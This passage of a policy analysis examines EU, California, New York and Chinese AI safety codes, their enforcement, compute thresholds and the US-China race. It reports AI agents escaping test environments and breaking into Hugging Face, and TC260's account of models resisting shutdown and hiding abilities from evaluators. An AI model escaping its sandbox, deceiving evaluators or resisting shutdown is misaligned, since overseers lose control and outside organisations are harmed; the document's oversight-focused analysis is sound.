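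The code is better designed for sudden jumps in capability. A company must update its report if it has reason to think that further training, access to new tools, more computing power or a near miss has seriously weakened its case for the model's safety. If it has deliberately improved a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the improved version. But if it discovers an unexpected ability in a model already on the market, it only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time."

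A jump in capability during training is harder to catch. The company has to run quick evaluations at set points, which it chooses itself. If automated research made a model much more capable between two of these points, the code wouldn't require the company to detect the change until the next one. The forecasts in the framework might help more. If a company expects to reach a dangerous tier in three months but needs six to build the safeguards, the AI Office can raise the problem before the model exists. The forecasts only work if the company makes them honestly and keeps them current, since automated research could make a six-month-old estimate worthless.

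### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the company to fix problems. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. According to Christoph, the largest fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that withholds information or blocks an evaluation can be fined up to 1 percent or €7.5 million, even if its model is safe.

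A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could therefore face a fine of $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. That is still small compared with what frontier developers hope to win. In the two-team race described earlier, with a prize of $100 billion, a fine of this size that was certain to be imposed would raise the highest safety level a code can sustain from 0.25 to only about 0.27.

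Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, only three weeks after its powers took effect, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, who represents AI providers in Europe, had found the office very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers could reveal problems that companies leave out of their reports.

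OpenAI and Anthropic received questions about AI agents that had left their test environments over the summer and broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On December 6 the Commission still said it was assessing the companies' replies, and it is not publicly known to have fined anyone or restricted a model under these rules.

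Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of its law on large online platforms. The Commission opened cases against several platforms soon after that law took effect, but none led to a fine in the first year. If the AI investigations move at the same speed, a penalty for the summer's incidents would not come before the end of 2027, when the models involved may be long obsolete.

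The Act lets a company under investigation propose commitments, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. A voluntary promise to improve the isolation of test environments, for example, could become an enforceable duty without years of litigation. Christoph warns that vague promises would be counterproductive, because other developers would conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

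Critics have repeatedly complained about the office's resources. Five members of the European Parliament wrote in May that its staffing did not match its tasks, and Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding the office, but in October Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, still described dissatisfaction within Europe with the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

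### Whether the Act covers escapes from testing

The planned investigations depend on the scope of the exemption for research and testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He considered it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes from a test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, similarly concludes that the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, probably falls outside the duty to report incidents.

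An unnamed Commission official described the exemption more narrowly to Euronews, saying that the Commission will not police testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The attack affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take a position between these two. They argue that OpenAI had to report the attack, and note that it told the AI Office, but they warn that similar future incidents may not be reportable.

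Scannell's reading better fits the wording of the exemption, which protects activity before release without mentioning its effects, but the Commission's better fits the purpose of the law, since an escaped model harms people just as much if it is unfinished. The answer could also depend on whether the models were already on sale. The Next Web reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe when the attack happened, the exemption would not obviously protect further tests of it.

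Stanciuc mentions that the Commission might also have a case if the escapes count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A case on this ground would have the widest consequences for safety codes. If the Commission won, developers would have duties while they were still building a model. If it lost, a company could avoid most of the Act's supervision by doing its riskiest work before release.

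### Access to the European market as leverage

Europe has few frontier developers, so its influence over foreign ones comes mainly from their wish to sell there. The case for this leverage is reasonably strong. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the regulator can still act against laboratories based in the US. Fines depend on worldwide revenue, and a company that withholds its newest model from Europe still has older ones on sale there. Safety work is also hard to divide by region. Once a company has tested a model and built safeguards to satisfy the AI Office, it has little reason to remove them elsewhere.

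In the race model, losing the European market could matter more than a fine. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the prize, exclusion would carry a penalty of 0.2, which would raise the sustainable safety level in the earlier example from 0.25 to 0.5. The opposing argument is that a company in a decisive race is competing for a future advantage rather than current sales. If it thinks the first developer to automate AI research will gain far more than today's market is worth, Europe might represent only a fiftieth of what is at stake, and the sustainable level would be 0.275.

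A company could also delay its release in Europe and continue everywhere else. If it earns a fifth of its revenue there, a three-month delay costs it at most 5 percent of one year's revenue. Halting development for three months could let competitors overtake it. A developer under pressure would much rather delay the European release, which would not slow the race.

Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU before. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but brought it to the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. Anthropic's Claude chatbot reached the EU in May 2024, ten months after its public launch in the United States and Britain. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the EU until the following February. Meta went further, saying in July 2024 that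 it would withhold a coming multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, because European rules were too unpredictable. Its April 2025 license for Llama 4 barred companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models.

The four cases are weak evidence about the code itself, because they all came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and privacy law was a more prominent obstacle than rules on catastrophic risk. They do show that large developers can tolerate a delay of several months in Europe and that most eventually want to enter the market. None of the developers is known to have slowed its work elsewhere while it waited.

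Anthropic's Mythos is a more recent test, though it concerned access for European authorities rather than a public launch. The EU asked for access to the model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. During that time, IAPP reported, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice, while OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model. A Commission spokesman pointed out that from August the AI Office would be able to insist on access. Anthropic agreed before then, which suggests that the approaching powers, or the comparison with OpenAI, had some effect. But during the months of waiting, Europe could not use Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own software.

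That dependence weakens the threat to take a model off the market. Virkkunen said in July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them. The Commission would be reluctant to ban a tool that European banks and power companies needed for defense. It also has to consider the US government's reaction. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

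The prospect of losing access to the European market has probably been enough to make developers provide documents, evaluations and incident reports, which are a small burden compared with losing their European customers. It is much less likely to make a company stop training a model that it believes could decide who wins the AI race, and no company is publicly known to have done so because of the code. The EU has the least leverage over a foreign developer that publishes its weights and earns little in Europe. The Commission could order such a company to withdraw its model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

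## Laws in California and New York that enforce companies' own frameworks

Under California and New York law, a company writes and publishes its own safety standards and faces a fine if it breaks them. This gives companies more discretion than the European code, whose signatories have to follow a text they cannot change. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

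### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places most of its duties on large frontier developers, which use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers and the security of unreleased model weights. The act doesn't specify which tests to run, how much risk to accept or when to stop.

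A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. Google took 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish its model card. A similar delay would now break the law if the model was above the threshold.

The act covers internal deployment better than the European code does. A company's framework must address the risks of using its own models internally, and the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments made these summaries confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes.

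### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, removed the ban and brought the act close to California's.

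Both states now use the same threshold for a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original New York bill had also required more than $100 million in computing costs. The amendments replaced this cost test with a $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written news report.

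| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
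| Who enforces it | The attorney general, through the courts | The Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules |

The last row may be the most important difference. California's attorney general can sue a company only over the framework it wrote and the act's few fixed duties. A New York regulator with broad power to make rules might be able to require more precise frameworks, although it has not yet had the chance to try.

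### Why a vague framework is safer in court

Suppose two companies each release four models in a year and run three tests on each model. The first promised to run five named tests on every model, so it has broken its framework four times and could owe up to $4 million. The second promised "appropriate testing," so the attorney general could fine it only by proving that three tests were not appropriate.

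A company can also change its framework just before a release. For example, it might discover on March 1 that a safeguard its framework requires will not be ready for a release on March 10. It could remove the requirement on March 5, release the model on time, and publish the new framework with a justification on April 4, within the 30 days the act allows. A court might decide that the company had to follow the old framework until it published the new one. But if the company published the change on March 5, the act would not obviously prevent the release.

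The fines alone are too small to explain why a company would weaken its framework. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. A finding that the company broke state law could do more harm than the fine, because it would embarrass the company and help plaintiffs in other lawsuits. The company's lawyers therefore have reason to prefer loose wording in the framework, even if its managers don't care about the fine.

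Some parts of the act discourage this. A company cannot leave out a subject it finds awkward, it must publicly justify any material change, and it may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. The European code also requires measurable risk tiers, so its signatories need a precise framework, but they might give that to European regulators and publish a looser one in California.

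There is only indirect evidence that companies have responded by promising less. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and in February 2026, eight weeks after the act took effect, it dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. These steps fit an attempt to reduce legal risk, but Anthropic gave other reasons. Before the act became law, Anthropic had already narrowed its security standard, in May 2025, and OpenAI had added its competitor clause. Competition can explain most of these changes without SB 53. A better test would be to score companies' frameworks from before and after January 2026 against the same criteria, such as the 65 that Stelling and colleagues used for the 2025 versions.

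### The first accusations and lawsuits

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, shortly after the company released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it did not think this model could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

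The accusation is unproven, and California is not publicly known to have acted on it. Still, it illustrates the incentive, because OpenAI would have had a much weaker defense if the framework had said plainly that a "High" rating was enough to require the safeguards.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July attack in which the company's experimental AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how closely it controlled those tests, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says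 it is working to address such behavior and that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab."

The allegations are close to the subject of SB 53, but the complaint's caption names two older, more general laws. One forbids unfair competition, including misleading business practices, and the other covers public nuisances. The state is asking for an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

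The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only a fine for a developer that breaks its framework, while the older laws also allow an injunction, which could change how OpenAI runs its tests. The older laws' fines are smaller per violation but could add up to more. If a court treated each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $250 million.

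SB 53 also may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. The act covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

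Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so the rule on deception is probably the only one that could apply. The European code, by contrast, asks for a report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because the definitions are so narrow, the summary could list very few incidents even for a year in which one company lost control of its agents dozens of times.

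A public interest law nonprofit has separately sued OpenAI over the attack. It argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control and "straightforwardly violated California law," according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. Private plaintiffs can cite a breach of the act as evidence, but they must sue under another law. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable in either case, and no company is publicly known to have paid a fine under SB 53.

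### How better algorithms erode a compute threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. SB 53 also counts that stage, so Kaplan's figure is directly comparable with the law's threshold.

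Most of these models are therefore not frontier models under either state's law. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because its largest models may have exceeded the computing threshold. But SB 53 does not require it to publish a risk summary when it releases a model below the threshold, and only encourages it to report incidents involving such models. The act also counts only the computing power used for a model's own training and later modifications. It doesn't mention the computing power used to train a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learned from, so a company might stay below the threshold by training a very large model for internal use and selling a smaller one trained on its outputs.

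The threshold becomes outdated because developers keep getting more from the same computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures this by how much less computing power a model needs to reach a given capability level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a model that needed exactly 10^26 operations when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025.

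| Years after signing | Operations needed for the same capability | What 10^26 operations can achieve, in 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a company could match the original model after three years with less than half a percent of the computing power. If the first training run cost $100 million, the later one would cost about $460,000, even if chips had not become any cheaper. The rate is uncertain, but a slower one would only delay the point at which such a model falls below the threshold. With a threefold yearly gain, the company would need a 27th of the original computing power after three years. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so at the sixfold rate an equally capable model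 would take about 15 months longer to fall below it.

Larger training runs have the opposite effect. If developers train with more computing power every year, a fixed threshold covers more of their models over time. Legislators could reasonably have expected this in 2025, but Anthropic's figures show that a developer can advance the frontier without crossing the threshold.

To keep SB 53's definitions current, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. At the sixfold rate, the computing power needed for a given capability will have fallen more than ninefold between the signing and that first deadline. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to amend the law to adopt them.

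A better measure is hard to find. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text before reinforcement learning. Better algorithms lower the loss, so it captures progress that a count of operations misses. But as Kaplan points out, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company also can't be sure of a model's loss before training it, and SB 53 tells the department to favor definitions that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Companies can estimate computing power before training, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high.

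Legislators could drop the technical threshold for large companies and cover every general-purpose model from a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. That would include the Claude models that now fall below the threshold. It would still miss small companies, and this gap would become a bigger problem if the cost of building a dangerous model fell as fast as the table suggests. The California Legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that it might then need another law.

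### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government could also block state laws before they become outdated. In November 2025 Congress considered adding a clause to its annual defense bill that would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI risks. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that on December 11 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard." Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

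The most developed proposal in Congress was a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would override state laws specifically on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and SB 53 and the RAISE Act are such laws. In exchange, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

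Preemption would not necessarily make developers less accountable, because frequent audits could be a stronger check than a framework the company writes and interprets itself. That would depend largely on what the auditors could see and whether they could act on a bad result. Three years is also a long time to prevent states from responding to new dangers when models change every few months.

Congress had not overridden either state's act by early December 2026. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Its claim about the president is well supported, because the executive order tells agencies to challenge state laws but cannot repeal them. Its claim about agencies is more debatable, because Congress can give an agency the power to make rules that displace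 state law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard.

Such a standard would override SB 53, which under its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If Congress suspended the state laws without replacing them, a developer could break its own framework without risking a fine under either act, though the European code would still bind the companies that signed it.

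## China's developers and codes, and what changes if China leads

The laws in California and New York can do little about a developer whose staff, computers and customers are mostly in China, and no major Chinese developer has signed the European code. China has its own safety codes, but the one with the best-known signatories contains no promise to hold back a dangerous model, and the one with the clearest limits is a proposal that companies are free to ignore.

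### Three Chinese codes

China's AI Industry Alliance, a trade body guided by the industry ministry, published its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, they promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

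Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that some of the Chinese text's wording is identical to that of the Seoul pledges. The main difference is that the Seoul pledges center on limits for intolerable risk, whereas the Chinese text covers data security more fully and has a specific line on safety measures for open-source projects. Singer suggests that Beijing may have considered fixed limits too restrictive while it wanted AI to help the economy.

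The ministry's backing gives the promises some weight. The Alliance's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so companies have reason to expect its pledges to shape future regulation too.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, from July 2025, is much closer to the safety frameworks of Western companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, as an example for developers to adopt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes its two thresholds. A model that approaches a "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, and crossing it can lead to limits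 on development or release. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had presented the yellow line as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's.

The third code comes from the state. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of China's internet regulator and has updated it every year since 2024. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators and broke out of tests into real systems. But it names innovation as the first priority, and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety because they can cut off chips and software.

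Framework 3.0 is voluntary, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The 2025 version offered few remedies. It warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but proposed only a more careful assessment of how flaws spread, which the Carnegie Endowment found unsatisfying.

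China has binding rules, including a requirement that companies register public chatbots with the government before launching them. Those rules were written mainly to regulate content. Chinese safety tests likewise focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasize extreme risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

### What Chinese companies did

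Outsiders can't easily tell whether the 17 companies kept their promises. CAICT, the state think tank that announced the commitments, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk and four lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT anonymizes most of its reported results, so customers can't use them to choose a safer model, and a bad result doesn't hurt a company's reputation.

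Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested leading models against its own framework that month. Its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), found that none had crossed a red line, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. In August 2026, however, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

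Two Chinese companies then took precautions at some sacrifice to themselves. In August 2026 Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages because people might misuse it. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users got access later, and Z.ai published the weights last. In November it published guidance for the whole field with Concordia AI. In that guidance, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer should judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a skilled team could make from it. Such teams can remove safeguards cheaply. In one study, training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated advanced methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The guidance therefore sets stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and developers who follow it should suspend the release of any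 model that crosses a red line.

The guidance does not cover loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Their view is debatable because nobody can correct or switch off every copy of an open model that turns out to behave dangerously. Z.ai helped write the guidance two and a half years after promising in Seoul to publish a framework of its own, which it had still not done by June 2026.

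Moonshot took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model scored 33 percent, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the model's weights 12 days after the release.

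Filtering the training data is still a sensible choice for an open model. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defenses available, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. However, an attacker can supply the missing information while using the model, and a model that scores 81 percent probably needs little of it. Moonshot has signed neither the Seoul pledges nor the European code, so they can't explain its decision. The company weakened a product it was trying to sell against American rivals, which shows that a developer in second place will sometimes accept a small disadvantage for safety.

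### The size of the US lead

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

For the rest of 2026, a rougher measure of the gap is how long Chinese companies took to face a problem that an American company had already faced. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April because of its hacking skills. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 four months later, and Moonshot curbed Kimi about six months later. The true gap in hacking ability may be larger than these delays, because a company that plans to publish its weights should take precautions at a lower level of capability.

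Rankings also suggest that the United States was still ahead in December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but that the strongest public models all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the lead, but this estimate covers only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

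### Distillation and the narrowing gap

Part of the dispute over this lead concerns distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale."

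Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated these to produce 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

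These documents show that distillation is widespread, but they don't show how much of China's progress it explains. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. The second account is more plausible for the best models, because distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

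When US officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

### If China stays close behind

As long as China is about half a year behind, Western codes cover every company at the frontier, but their protection is temporary. Once a Chinese developer openly releases a model as capable as one that American companies keep behind safeguards, anyone can download it and remove its protections. An attacker whose requests Claude refuses can then use the open model instead. The American safeguards will still have given defenders about six months to prepare. That helps a great deal with software flaws, which companies can often fix in weeks, but much less with biological weapons, because new vaccines and better detection take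 longer.

An open release can also loosen other developers' duties. It ends the European code's security duty for models weaker than the one released, and it could trigger OpenAI's competitor clause. Tse and colleagues likewise consider the added risk of an open model minimal if the same abilities are already cheap and easy to get. A developer could abuse this argument by pointing to an American model that has the same skills but refuses to use them for an attack. A fair comparison would count only what an attacker can actually get the American model to do.

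Outsiders have the most leverage in this situation. Chinese developers want American chips, and the US government said in November that it would restrict their access further. Business customers abroad can demand safety documents before they adopt a model, although a customer who can run a free model privately may care more about the savings. European regulators can fine companies that earn money in Europe, but they have less power over a developer that mainly gives its model weights away.

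The websites that distribute models hold much of the remaining control. Two of the most important, Hugging Face and GitHub, are American companies, so Western governments could require them to check who downloads the most dangerous models. But users could turn to the Chinese site ModelScope, and restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

### If China draws level or goes ahead

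If China and the United States were equally advanced in AI, Western codes would cover only some of the leading companies. The European code would still bind its signatories, but Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead would no longer apply. Its other promise to delay would depend on evidence about the safety of Chinese models as well as American ones. In the race model, evenly matched teams keep to a code only if breaking it carries a penalty, and a European fine works only if the Chinese team also risks being fined.

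Chip controls would have failed to preserve the lead, although they might still limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies could run. But a deal might be easier to reach, because a freeze between equal countries would not require either to accept second place.

If China took the lead, Western codes would bind only the followers. The race model still supports keeping them, because when the follower is bound, the leader can take more precautions and still win. This helps only if the leader actually takes those precautions. American politicians would also probably blame the codes for putting American companies behind.

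Chinese companies and their government would then make the most important decisions about safety. Beijing has strong tools for enforcing caution. It can refuse to register a product, and Singer notes that Chinese industry initiatives usually follow the government's priorities. It is much less clear that Beijing would slow down a company that had just overtaken the United States.

If China led, foreign governments would have little to offer it or withhold from it. Customers would want access to the best model, and China could refuse to provide it, just as European authorities had to wait months for access to Mythos. Open releases might also become rarer, because publishing weights helps a follower win users but would give away a leader's advantage. China introduced new AI export controls in October 2026, though Concordia AI concluded that they did not mean the end of open weights. If a leading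 Chinese company kept publishing its best models, defenders would lose the months of warning they now have.

### How Washington reacted to DeepSeek

The US reaction to DeepSeek gives some evidence of how such a surprise affects safety policy. On January 20, 2025, the company released R1, an open model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model on reasoning tests. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool on February 2 and published the tool's safety report more than three weeks later.

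In February Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's final statement, while China signed it, according to AI Safety in China.

Some of this would have happened without DeepSeek. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out, a week before the market reacted. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others published their first safety frameworks in the weeks after that reaction, so the companies had not abandoned their pledges. OpenAI added its competitor clause that April, but competition from other rivals could explain that just as well. DeepSeek's clearest effects were on the speed of releases and on what politicians felt able to say about safety.

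In 2026, the surprise of Mythos put AI safety back on the agenda between Washington and Beijing, as ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* describes. Both governments saw from Mythos that the technology was dangerous. DeepSeek had earlier had the opposite effect by showing Americans that a rival was close.

### Does restraint hand the race to China?

The White House argues that it does. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 says that the United States is racing its adversaries and that, to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." Trump's AI adviser David Sacks estimated in June 2025 that China was perhaps only three to six months behind. When Amodei proposed legislation to pace frontier AI development in November 2026, Sacks called it "regulatory capture," according to Axios. That is a claim about Amodei's motives, and it could be true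 even if the policy were sound.

The stronger argument about China is that Western codes slow only the companies that obey them, and a country that fell behind might not be able to catch up. In the race models, a less careful follower can also win if only the leader makes a moderate safety promise.

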